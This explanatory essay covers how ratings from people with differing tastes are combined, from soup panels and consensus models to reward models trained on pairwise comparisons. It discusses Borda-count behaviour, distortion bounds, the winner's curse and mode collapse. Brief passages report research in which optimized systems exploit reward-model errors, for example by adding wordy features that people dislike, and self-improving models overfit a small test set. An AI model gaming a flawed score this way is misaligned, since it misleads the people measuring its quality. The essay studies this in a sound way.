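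List accepts that evidence alone can't settle these comparisons of feeling, but denies that this makes them impossible. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that several incompatible translations can fit everything a foreign speaker says and does, but translators manage by following established conventions. Similarly, we can settle comparisons of feeling by assuming a fixed link between feelings and something observable. Bartoshuk did this when she compared tastes with tones on the assumption that hearing is unrelated to tasting.

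A company doesn't have to take a side in this dispute if it uses the mean only to forecast ratings, but it does if it picks soup A because people would be happier with it overall.

### Models that assume one hidden answer

Some statistical models build in the assumption that each item has a single correct answer that nobody recorded. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known one in 1979, for cases where several doctors assess the same patient. Applied to soups that tasters call "bitter" or "not bitter", it works like this:

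1. Take the majority's answer as a first guess at the truth about each soup.
2. Estimate how often each taster says "bitter" when the soup is supposedly bitter, and how often when it isn't.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each soup is bitter, so that informative tasters count for more.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

This is sensible if the tasters differ only in skill. Suppose that six of nine tasters can taste the main bitter compound. They say "bitter" for 90% of the soups that contain it and 10% of the others. The other three can't taste it and say "bitter" 10% of the time whatever is in the soup. Once the model has learned these rates, each "bitter" from one of the six multiplies the odds that the soup is bitter by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The other three tasters' answers multiply the odds by 1, so they have no effect. If the prior odds are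 even and all six say "bitter", the odds become about 530,000 to 1 (9⁶ to 1).

This is an excellent conclusion about the compound, but it is wrong about how the soup tastes to a third of the panel. The model treats their consistent reports as errors, and its confidence increases as the evidence accumulates.

When a minority's tastes are opposite to the majority's, the model treats their dislike as evidence that a soup is good. Suppose three people each say "dislike" for 90% of the soups the model rates as good and 10% of those it rates as bad. Each "dislike" from one of them then multiplies the model's odds that the soup is good by 9.

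Anthropologists have a related method, cultural consensus theory, which A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced in 1986. A researcher asks members of a community questions, such as which illnesses are contagious, without knowing what answers the community considers correct. In the simplest yes-or-no version, person i knows the shared answer with probability D_i and otherwise flips a coin. Two people then give the same answer with probability

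D_i·D_j + (1 − D_i·D_j)/2

If Ana's D is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.5, they agree 70% of the time. Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of their Ds, 0.4. With at least three people, the researcher can work out everyone's D from how often each pair agrees, and then give the more knowledgeable people more weight.

Unlike a plain average, this method can check its main assumption, that people share one set of answers. If they do, a single factor should reproduce nearly all of the corrected agreement between them. As a rule of thumb, the largest eigenvalue, which measures how much the first factor accounts for, should be at least three times the second. Negative values of D also suggest that the assumption may be wrong.

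The rule can miss a minority. Suppose the corrected agreement is 0.5 within both the group of six tasters and the group of three. If the two groups agree with each other only by chance, the eigenvalues are 3 and 1.5, and the data fail. But people who can't taste the compound will still agree with the others about soups that don't contain it. If that raises the corrected agreement between the groups to 0.25, the ratio is about 3.7 and the data pass, even though the groups have different answers. Royce Anders and Batchelder extended the theory in 2012 to allow several sets of answers, so researchers can check whether two or three consensuses fit better than one.

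Even if researchers find only one consensus, people's departures from it may be stable private tastes instead of errors.

### Tests for an average

The following tests can show how far an average applies beyond the people who produced it and whether it is related to anything in the soup, but they cannot show that bitterness feels the same to Ana and Ben.

One test of an average is whether a new panel reproduces it. A large panel's average will usually pass if the new people come from the same population, so passing supports only a claim about that population. Asking people elsewhere is a stricter test. The soup that averaged 40 in one town and 30 in the other would fail it, and the company would learn that its average depended on which town's residents it asked.

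To find out how well the mean predicts a new taster's ratings, the company should compare the mean's predictions with predictions from that taster's own earlier ratings. In the Vienna study of faces and paintings, the reported variances imply that a very large panel's average would correlate at about 0.71 with one woman's ratings of faces, compared with 0.80 for her own ratings from the other session. For abstract paintings, the figures would be 0.43 and 0.73. The average is therefore a reasonable stand-in for one person's opinion of faces but a poor one for abstract paintings.

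**Someone finds a physical cause.** The key in the cask is the ideal case because it explains the reports and anyone can inspect it. A statistical link is weaker evidence because it may come from a shared prejudice, such as the beer enthusiasts' low opinion of lager.

**Changing that cause changes the reports.** The tasters should not know which sample has changed. In a similar test, trained tasters preferred the Leuven team's altered beer to the original. The company should also look at each person's change, because a masking ingredient that raises six tasters' liking by 15 points and lowers three tasters' liking by 15 raises the mean by 5. As a control, it can change only the soup's name or price. If the ratings shift just as much, the average may be measuring the soup's reputation.

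## How one reward model combines raters who feel different things

A company that averages ratings can see the average it is using. If it instead fits one reward model to comparisons from all its raters, the training never calculates an average liking. The model must still combine Ana's choices with Ben's, because it gives each soup a single score.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input. The obvious example is the rater's identity, but hidden context also includes the standard a rater has in mind, the day of the week, and random noise that might make the same rater choose differently tomorrow. The three researchers proved that when there is hidden context, a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, which is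 how often each option wins, averaged over all opponents and all raters.

### Why the scores follow the win rates

Let p_ac be the share of people who choose soup a over soup c. The model predicts σ(r_a − r_c) for that share, where σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) and r_a and r_c are the soups' scores. If training raises r_a slightly, the loss from this pair changes in proportion to the predicted share minus the actual one. At the best fit, those differences must cancel out for every soup:

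Σ_c σ(r_a − r_c) = Σ_c p_ac

The model can therefore be wrong about every pair, as long as each soup's predicted wins add up to its actual wins.

Suppose soup *a* has a higher score than soup *b*. The model then predicts that *a* beats *b* and does better than *b* against every other soup, so *a* has a higher predicted total of wins. Since the predicted totals equal the actual ones, *a* won more often.

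The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate score for each soup that training can set freely. A penalty on large scores doesn't change the result, but uneven pairing can. If everyone shared one set of scores, the formula would correct for the strength of the soups each one was compared with. When people disagree, no single set of scores fits all the pairs, so the ranking can depend on which pairs the company serves most often. A model that calculates scores from ingredients may also be unable to give each soup the score that fits best.

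The problem remains without a reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds the same link to the Borda count in direct preference optimization, which trains the generating system directly on the comparisons.

### The majority's favorite comes second

Suppose 55% of people rank three soups A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Everyone chooses according to their ranking.

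| Soup | Wins against the others | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% against B, 55% against C | 55% | 0 |
| B | 45% against A, 100% against C | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| C | 45% against A, 0% against B | 22.5% | −0.99 |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but the reward model ranks B first. It predicts from the scores that 63% of people would choose B over A, when only 45% do.

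B is a reasonable choice, since nobody ranks it last and 45% of people rank A last. But the company should worry that the result depends on C, which is nobody's favorite. Without C, A beats B 55–45. The company could therefore change the winner without noticing, just by choosing which recipes to test. Tasters could also change it by ranking their favorite's closest rival last.

The model can reject an option that both the majority and the average favor, so B's win doesn't show that it protects average liking. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options. The first is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, the second is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and the third is worth 2 to everyone. Their averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. The first beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, but the model prefers the second because it has a higher average win rate, 65%, from beating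 the third with 90% of the vote and losing to the first with 40%.

### Severe pain counts as one lost comparison

Suppose the company compares a chili soup, X, with a milder version, Y. For 90% of people, X is better by 1 unit of liking. For the other 10%, the burn is painful and X is worse by 20 units. X wins nine comparisons out of ten, so its score is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. But the average change in liking from serving X instead of Y is

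0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1

If the units mean the same for everyone, the company would be choosing the soup that is worse for its customers on average.

Noisy choices reveal little about how intense a strong feeling is. If each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who values X 5 units less than Y already picks Y more than 99% of the time. If that gap were four times as large for a tenth of the population, X's overall share of choices would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

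Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda count is also its percentile in each person's own ranking, averaged across people. If Ana ranks ten soups, the worst one gets the same low percentile whether she finds it dull or agonizing. Ignoring intensity can be useful because it limits the influence of a few people with extreme or exaggerated feelings, but for pain, the extreme cases are often the ones that matter most.

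Under mild conditions, the Borda order matches the order of average liking if people's departures from each soup's average are independent and follow the same distribution for every soup. Ordinary carelessness might come close to this, but a bitter compound that only some people can taste would not, because it increases disagreement only about the soups that contain it.

A model fitted to ratings by least squares learns the average rating instead. Switching from ratings to comparisons therefore changes how the model combines people's answers, as well as removing differences in how they use the scale. With ratings, the painful soup would lose if the scale went low enough and people used it in similar ways.

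No method of fitting the comparisons can always recover the average value people place on an option. Suppose soup A is worth 0 to everyone. In one town, soup B is worth +3 to half the people and −1 to the rest. In another, it is worth +1 to half and −3 to the rest. Both towns split 50–50 between the soups, but B's average is +1 in the first town and −1 in the second. A method that uses only the choices must give the same answer for both towns, so it will be wrong about at least one.

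### Divided or undecided?

A 50–50 split between soups A and B doesn't show that people disagree. Half of them might always choose A and the other half always B, or everyone might be unsure and equally likely to choose either. A company could respond to the first situation by selling both soups, and to the second by selling whichever is cheaper. But if each person makes only one anonymous choice, the two situations produce the same data, however many people take part.

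Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show how repeated choices separate them. These three populations all split evenly between A and B:

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person gives two different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 50% | 0% |
| Half choose A 90% of the time, half choose B 90% of the time | 50% | 18% |
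| Everyone chooses A half the time | 50% | 50% |

The gap between the two columns measures lasting disagreement. If each person's leaning runs from −1 (always B) to +1 (always A), the gap is half the variance of those leanings. In the second population, the leanings are −0.8 and +0.8, so their variance is 0.64 and the gap is 32 percentage points.

Not everyone has to repeat their choices, because a smaller sample can provide the second column. But if only 100 people repeat a comparison, the margin of error for the rate of changed answers can be about 10 percentage points.

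Repeating a question still can't distinguish a person who wavers between two real preferences from one who has no preference and picks something only because an answer is required. Saravanan and colleagues suggest letting people decline to choose, to help separate the two. Their proofs also assume that a person's two answers are independent once we know that person's leaning. A taster who recognizes the soup and copies the earlier answer would violate this assumption and look more decided than they are. The paper's experiments use only simulated data, so they don't show how often this happens with real tasters.

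### Confident scores for divided items

In theory, if raters are evenly split between two options, a reward model trained on enough of their comparisons should give both options similar scores. In practice, reward models have to generalize to pairs they haven't seen, and they often predict a clear winner even when raters are evenly split.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which three to five raters compared each pair of chatbot replies. Raters clearly disagreed about which reply was better for 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers examined samples of these pairs by hand and judged that most of the disagreements came from differing views on matters such as how long a reply should be or what an unclear request meant. Errors in the replies contributed to only 14% and 24% of the sampled disagreements.

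The researchers then trained reward models and measured how strongly each model favored the reply it scored higher. One model predicted helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, using labels combined across raters. Its two scores differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on the better reply, by 1.34 when each reply had raters who strongly preferred it, and still by 0.86 when most raters had called the pair a tie. The 0.86 is partly an artifact, because the researchers always subtracted the lower score from the higher one, so random errors widen the gap. But this affects all three groups, and can't explain why strong disagreement reduced the gap so little.

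Training on every rater's label instead of a combined one made the models less confident overall, but they still treated pairs that divided raters much like pairs they agreed on. Two much larger reward models showed the same pattern. One gave its preferred reply an 84% chance of winning when raters agreed, and 76% when most had called the pair a tie.

The 2026 work on repeated choices qualifies these findings. Zhang and colleagues had several raters judge each pair, but each rater judged it only once, so their data can't show how much of the disagreement would last. Their explanations for the disagreement are plausible, but a rater who preferred the longer reply might still have chosen differently a week later. The models should have been less confident in either case, whether the raters were divided or merely unsure.

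### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each soup, and predicts

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training chooses the means and spreads that make the recorded choices most probable.

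Suppose soups C and D both have a mean of 0, but C has a spread of 0.5 and D has a spread of 3. Each is compared with a poor soup (mean −2) and an excellent one (mean +2), which both have a spread of 0.5:

| | Wins against the poor soup | Wins against the excellent soup |
|---|---|---|
| C, which people rate alike | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| D, which divides them | 74% | 26% |

C and D have the same average win rate, so an ordinary reward model would score them the same. The new method can tell them apart because D does surprisingly badly against poor soups and surprisingly well against excellent ones. It can therefore detect that raters disagree without knowing who made which choice, but it needs comparisons with many different soups.

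A normal curve has only one peak, so it can't show that people either love or hate a soup. The second version can, because it learns a separate probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores. Both versions treat a person's feelings about two soups as unrelated, which is unrealistic when both contain chili.

To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within an option)

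r² resembles the items' share of the variation in single ratings. The researchers tested it on comparisons of chatbot replies, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. So that the model couldn't guess the standard from the request, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons using the opposite standard. With the simpler version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the two together. The second version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the added disagreement, but their figures differ so much that r² is better for comparing datasets than for measuring how divided a single dataset is.

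Using the spread can also make a system more cautious. The researchers tested the models on pairs of replies to requests meant to trick a chatbot into causing harm. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of the pairs. With the ten-score version, scoring each reply by a value near the bottom of its predicted range cut this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Scoring by the average of the range, which ignores the spread, favored the harmful reply in 32% of the pairs, worse than the ordinary model.

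Later results also favor this approach. Zhang and colleagues trained their own distributional models on individual raters' judgments and tested whether the models could identify pairs on which raters disagreed. The models scored 0.16 higher than standard reward models on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A wide spread shows that choices vary, but it can't separate lasting differences between people from one person's inconsistency. If X, the chili soup, loses a tenth of its comparisons even against terrible soups, the model can learn that some people rank it very low, but not how much it hurts them.

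Another option is to keep several reward models. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a method by Halpern and colleagues that learns a set of models that splits on each pair in the same proportions as the raters. For the three soups, 11 models that rank them A, B, C and nine that rank them B, C, A would reproduce the 55–45 division exactly, but someone would still have to decide which soup to make.

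### How much liking can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated a method's distortion, which is the best achievable average liking divided by the average liking the method achieves, in the worst case. They assume that each person's liking for an option runs from 0 to 1 on a scale comparable between people, and that each person's choices follow Bradley–Terry, with a number β that sets how closely choices follow liking. At a β of 5, someone picks a soup they value at 1 over one they value at 0 about 99.3% of the time.

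With one comparison per person and many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. To see why, suppose there are many soups and one of them is special. About 20% of people value it at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value it at 0 and all the others at 0.1. When the special soup faces any other, the small group chooses it almost every time and the large group chooses it about 38% of the time, which adds up to 50%. Every other pair splits evenly too. The special soup's average is about 0.20 and every other soup's is about 0.08, but the comparisons contain no clue about which soup is special.

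Nash learning from human feedback matches this limit. The method looks for a mixture of options that no other mixture beats in head-to-head choices, so it would choose A in the three-soup example. At a β of 5, it guarantees at least 39% of the best achievable average, while Gölz and colleagues proved a guarantee of only 16% for the Borda count. As β grows, the Borda count's worst case becomes at least about twice as bad as Nash learning's.

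The bounds for the usual method, a reward model followed by training, become much worse when developers also keep the trained system close to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues found cases where the distortion grows exponentially with β. In these cases, people mostly compare options that the system rarely produces, and the reward model ranks the common options in the wrong order. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favorable analysis of a version that caps extreme rewards. As Brodkey and colleagues summarize it, the distortion then grows only in proportion to β if both options in each comparison come from the starting system. A company that plans to adjust a recipe generator should therefore have people taste the recipes the generator tends to produce.

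Worst cases may be rare. Brodkey and colleagues tested the losses on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one choice per person, then used those choices to learn a mixture, meaning how often to serve each coffee. They compared a single mixture for everyone with a method that could vary the mixture by age, gender, coffee expertise and whether people had children or worked from home. For the worst-served group, the average rating under its best fixed mixture averaged 1.28 times the rating under Nash learning's single mixture and 1.08 times the rating under the group-based method. That group therefore got about 78% and 93% of what its best mixture would have given it.

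Serving the four coffees equally often, with no learning, gave a ratio of 1.12. Learning one mixture from everybody's choices raised the population's average rating but left some groups worse off. The experiment did not test an ordinary reward model, and it treated one person's rating of 7 as worth the same as another's. It also kept every mixture fairly close to equal shares, which limited how far any method could favor the majority's coffee.

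## What happens when something is optimized for the average

A company that has a score for every recipe will usually make the one that scores highest. If the score is average liking, rather than the Borda count that a reward model learns from comparisons, whether that recipe suits anyone depends on how quickly people's liking falls as a soup gets further from their favorite.

### One recipe for two favorites

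Measure the sweetness x of a tomato soup from 0 to 10, and let p_i be the sweetness that person i likes best. If liking falls with the square of the distance from that favorite, person i's liking is

−(x − p_i)²

and the average over everyone works out to

−(x − p̄)² − V

where p̄ is the mean of the favorites and V is their variance. The company controls only the first term, which is zero when x equals p̄. The best recipe therefore has the mean favorite sweetness, and the average loss that remains is V.

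Suppose half the customers agree with Ana, who likes a sweetness of 2, and half agree with Ben, who likes 8. The best recipe has a sweetness of 5, which is nobody's favorite, and everyone loses 9 points. Serving everyone Ana's favorite would be worse, because Ben would lose 36 points and the average loss would rise to 18.

The company couldn't tell from the average ratings that it has two kinds of customer. The averages follow the curve −(x − 5)² − 9, which has the same shape as the curve for a panel in which everyone likes 5 best, only lower. Ana and Ben both rate the compromise −9, while their ratings of a soup at 2 differ by 36 points. The company can find the two groups only by looking at how each person's ratings change from soup to soup.

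### When the compromise loses

Squared loss means that a soup keeps getting worse at a growing rate as it moves away from the favorite. For many foods it seems more plausible that people reject anything far from their favorite about equally. A bell-shaped curve describes this:

liking = exp(−(x − p_i)² / 2σ²)

Liking is 1 at the favorite and close to 0 far away, and the width σ measures how tolerant people are. With Ana's and Ben's groups equal in size, the average liking is:

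| Width σ | Soup at 5 | Soup at 2 or 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (tolerant) | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 2 (fussy) | 0.32 | 0.51 |

The compromise works best when customers are tolerant enough that the two favorites are no more than 2σ apart. A bell curve is dome-shaped within σ of its peak and bends the other way farther out. If both favorites are more than σ from the midpoint, a small move towards Ana's favorite pleases her group more than it displeases Ben's, so the midpoint becomes a dip between two peaks.

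The company then has to pick a peak. If 60% of fussy customers share Ana's taste, a soup near 2 gets an average liking of 0.60 and a soup near 8 gets 0.41, so the company makes the first, which Ben's group rates at only about 0.01. The choice can also change abruptly. If Ana's group shrinks from 51% to 49% of customers, the best recipe jumps from about 2 to about 8, while under squared loss it would move only from 4.94 to 5.06.

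The rating scale itself can push the company towards the majority. A scale that ends at "dislike extremely" can't record that one disliked soup is much worse than another, so ratings level off for soups far from a person's favorite, much as the bell curve does.

### Moskowitz's segments

With squared loss, the lowest average loss a single recipe can achieve is the variance of people's favorites, which is the variance between groups plus the variance within them. If favorites also vary within each group with a variance of 1, one recipe has an average loss of 10, while two recipes, one for each group, have an average loss of 1. Food companies have used this idea for decades, largely because of the psychologist Howard Moskowitz.

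Moskowitz (1986), in *Sensory segmentation of fragrance preferences*, had 160 regular perfume users rate 15 women's perfumes without knowing the brands. For each person and each quality, such as floweriness, he fitted a curve

liking = A + B·level + C·level²

and found the level at which that person's liking peaked. He then grouped people whose peaks were similar. The average best floweriness was 47 out of 100, but it was 60 in one group, 42 in another and 30 in the third. A perfume made to the average would have been too flowery for the last group and not flowery enough for the first.

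Such groups may be partly an artifact, because a grouping program will divide people even if their tastes vary smoothly. Each curve also used only 15 ratings, so some people probably ended up in the wrong group. Moskowitz raised this worry himself and replied that similar groups had appeared in studies of coffee and cosmetics. A stronger check would be to repeat the ratings and see whether people stay in the same groups.

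Asking people to describe their tastes may hide the division between them. *Sensory Segmentation* (Moskowitz, 1992) reports that groups based on how liking changes with intensity are often opposites, while groups based on stated likes and dislikes are more alike.

His most famous case is spaghetti sauce. The Columbian's *Spaghetti emerges from the dark ages* retells the story from a talk by the writer Malcolm Gladwell. In the early 1980s, Moskowitz found that about a third of Americans liked their tomato sauce extra chunky, and the brand Prego brought out a line of it. This is a second-hand account of a commercial success, so it's weak evidence about how taste is distributed. But it fits the fussy-customer case, in which a company looking for one best sauce would overlook a third of its market.

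*Use of multi-market preference mapping to design efficient product portfolio* gives a better idea of what segmentation can gain. In the study, 405 people from three Asian markets rated eight coffee mixes. The researchers used the ratings to draw up a plan for ten markets that would replace ten products with three, with each market selling up to two. The share of people who could buy the one they liked best would rise from under 50% to over 80%. These are projections rather than sales, but they suggest that a company can please more people with fewer recipes if it stops designing one for each country's average.

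### The winner's score is partly luck

A real company doesn't know each recipe's true average liking. It has a panel's ratings or a model's predictions, and both contain errors. A recipe can get the top score because it is good or because an error raised its score, so the winner's score is usually too high, even if the scores are right on average.

The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01.

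Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of the effect. If true quality and errors both follow normal distributions, and the errors are independent, the best of N candidates has a score that is too high by an average of

(1 − h) · σ · κ_N

σ is now the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, and h is their reliability, the share of their variance that comes from real differences. κ_N is how far, on average, the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution lies above the mean. It is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and about 3.24 for 1,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the general rule that κ_N never exceeds √(2 ln N) and gets close to it as N grows. Searching through more candidates therefore raises the overstatement, but more and more slowly.

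Suppose true average liking varies across recipes with a standard deviation of 5 points. The table compares a reliable score (errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 points) with an unreliable one (10 points). Gains are in points above the average recipe.

| Recipes searched | Reliable score: apparent gain | Real gain | Unreliable score: apparent gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 11.5 | 2.3 |
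| 16 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 19.7 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 28.0 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 18.1 | 14.5 | 36.2 | 7.2 |

With the unreliable score, the predicted gain is twice as large, but the real gain is only half as large. The real gain still rises with the number of recipes, so under these assumptions a wider search does no harm, though it helps less than predicted.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small test. When the models reused the same 16 test questions, their final score was 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

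In a taste panel, the lucky error may come from the choice of panelists. If few of them can taste a certain bitter compound, every recipe that contains it will score too high, and one of those recipes is likely to win. The company should therefore serve the winner and its current soup to a new panel. Hu and Tang found that a similar check, with 64 unused questions, removed the bias on average, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

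### When more search makes the product worse

Errors don't always follow a normal distribution. If a model badly overrates one rare kind of recipe, a long search is much more likely to find it than a short one. If that kind makes up one in 1,000 candidates, the chance of finding at least one is 1% among 10 candidates and 98% among 4,096.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an artificial example of this kind. The true quality of the chosen output starts at about 0.31, rises to 0.68 as the search widens, and then falls towards 0.10 as the overrated output is chosen more often. In a second version, the model overrates an output that is already common, and quality falls from the start.

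The Leuven beer model has a flaw like this, because it never predicts that more ethyl acetate makes a beer worse. A program free to search all possible beers could therefore recommend a foul-smelling one, and testing the model on more commercial beers wouldn't reveal the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) illustrates the general problem with an example in which an accurate model, tested on separate data, recommends an option from a region with little data, and the gain it predicts is entirely illusory. So the company has to taste the recommended beer, not just check the model on typical recipes.

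Reward models for text have known errors that a search can exploit. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested superficial features of replies, such as wordiness. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's. A system trained to score well on these models would add more of these features, even though people, if anything, slightly dislike them.

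### Five burgers and a Big Mac

Tac, Gardner and Kuhl (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence creates delicious, sustainable, and nutritious burgers*, tested what a search based on popular taste can produce. They trained a model on 2,216 burger recipes from the website Food.com and had it generate a million new ones. For each of two "delicious" burgers, they discarded recipes too similar to existing ones and took the recipe the model had generated most often. They chose two "sustainable" burgers and a "nutritious" one the same way, but only from recipes with low environmental impact or high nutritional value, respectively. One of the sustainable burgers also had to contain both beef and mushrooms. A chef worked out how to cook them all.

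At a restaurant in San Francisco, 101 people tasted all five and a Big Mac without knowing which was which, and rated each from 1 to 7:

| Burger | Mean overall liking | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Delicious 2 | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| Delicious 1 | 5.5 | not given |
| Big Mac | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Sustainable 1 (mushroom) | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Nutritious (bean) | 3.8 | 1.7 |

The second sustainable burger, a blend of beef and mushrooms, did not differ significantly from the Big Mac. The Star's *Scientists develop AI to create the perfect burger* (2026) says the AI burgers at least matched the Big Mac, but the mushroom and bean burgers scored significantly lower.

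The best burger, Delicious 2, has a modest lead over the Big Mac. If ratings followed a normal distribution and a person's ratings of the two burgers were unrelated, about 58% of people would rate Delicious 2 higher. The difference in overall liking was only just statistically significant, and the researchers did not correct for making 15 such comparisons with the Big Mac. But they treated the ratings as if different people had tasted each burger. Comparing each person's own ratings would probably have been a more sensitive test.

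The Big Mac also had a disadvantage. In *Texture Independently Drives Liking in AI-Generated Alternative Protein Burgers* (2026), Tac, Koosis and Kuhl report that it came from McDonald's and waited on a heated tray, while the restaurant served the other burgers fresh. The test therefore shows that people liked the burgers made from the generated recipes, but it can't separate the effect of the recipe from the effects of freshness and cooking.

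The model's training data didn't include ratings of how much people liked the recipes. The researchers used popularity as a stand-in for taste, which favors the most common kind of burger over a blend of all kinds, much as the bell-shaped curves favor the larger group. But people also repeat recipes because they are cheap or easy, and a rare recipe isn't necessarily unpopular. The Big Mac sells in more than 100 countries, yet the model generated 7.3 million recipes on average before it produced a match.

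The mushroom burger's ratings also varied more than the Big Mac's. Some people may have loved it, in which case a company that kept only the burgers with the highest averages would drop one with loyal customers. *Generative AI enables human-centered design of sustainable plant-based foods* (Tac and Kuhl, 2026) reports that a later mushroom burger did better, averaging 5.3, the same as the Big Mac. However, the Big Mac's score came from the earlier tasting, and the chef had adjusted the new burger's quantities.

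### Fewer kinds of pictures and answers

A company picks one burger, but an image or language model can produce something different each time. Training it on a pooled score tends to remove that variety. If developers add a penalty of strength β for departing from the starting model, the best possible trained model produces option x with a probability proportional to

p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where p₀(x) is the starting model's probability and r(x) is the score. Suppose a recipe generator starts out producing soups A and B equally often, and 75% of people prefer A, so that their Bradley–Terry scores differ by 1.1. With β at 1, the trained generator produces A 75% of the time, matching people's choices. With β at 0.5 it produces A 90% of the time, and with β at 0.1 it produces B about once in 59,000 recipes, though a quarter of people prefer it.

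*DiverseGRPO* (2025) gives a related explanation for image models. The reward model scores each picture separately, so the tenth nearly identical picture scores as high as the first, and the score does not reward variety.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, studied image models trained on a popular reward model. They wrote 3,200 prompts asking for particular kinds of people, styles, layouts and lighting, and found that the trained models tended to produce similar faces and a single glossy style. Part of the cause was a bias in the reward model. For one prompt that called for minimalism, the reward model gave a high score to an oily, overworked picture that a person scored low. When the team corrected for this bias, the pictures became more varied and people preferred them, so in this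 case the models did not have to lose variety to give people what they wanted.

Optimization doesn't always reduce variety. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the random noise from which an image generator starts. The researchers trained it separately on three reward models and compared eight pictures for each of 100 prompts. After 800 training steps, the version trained on an aesthetic score kept more than 99% of the original variety. The test measures how much the eight pictures differ from one another, so it would miss a change they share, such as all eight becoming glossier.

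*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that traces language models' loss of variety to training on preferences. After that training, for between 40% and 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test, all the answers to a question meant the same thing. But these are factual questions, where giving the same answer every time is often good. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some families of models lose most of their variety earlier, when they learn to imitate example answers.

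That paper also describes a cause that better reward models wouldn't remove. Raters tend to favor conventional replies, meaning those a model already gives a high probability before preference training, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that captured the raters' preferences perfectly would therefore still favor conventional replies. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) adds that where people's values differ, uniform answers inevitably represent one part of the population better than the rest.

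### Do tastes follow the product?

If shops sell only soup with a sweetness of 5, Ana and Ben may come to like it, because repeated exposure often makes people like something more. Suppose their favorites, 2 and 8, each move a tenth of the remaining distance towards 5 every year. After ten years they are at about 4 and 6, and the average loss has fallen from 9 to 1.1. The company's ratings have improved even though the soup hasn't changed, which makes it look as if 5 was the right choice all along.

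The ratings could also rise without any change in taste. If the people who dislike the soup most stop buying it, the remaining customers will be happier on average. People who eat only one kind of soup may also start using the rating scale differently.

The evidence that AI products change taste is indirect. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites research in which groups using language models came up with more similar ideas, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* notes that people's reliance on the same few models adds to the convergence. Both concern what people produce with a model's help. Someone may accept a conventional sentence because it saves time and still prefer to read an unusual one.

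A direct test would randomly assign people to eat either the average soup or a varied selection for several months. Everyone would then choose among unlabelled soups, including some unlike anything either group had been eating. If the first group's choices had moved towards the average soup, their taste would have changed.

Training data can narrow even if tastes stay the same. If cooks upload generated burgers to Food.com, the next model will learn that those burgers are common. A method that treats popularity as a measure of taste would then favor them more strongly, even though nobody likes them more than before.

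### In defense of the average

The average is a good target when people's favorites are close together. If their favorites have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the sweetness scale, people lose only 0.25 points with the average recipe, and separate recipes would hardly be worth making. People's preferences are probably also close for some of what developers optimize. In the study of starting noise, training on one reward model did not lower the average score from any of the others, which suggests that the pictures improved in ways many people would like. But the reward models may share biases, so people's own ratings would be better evidence.

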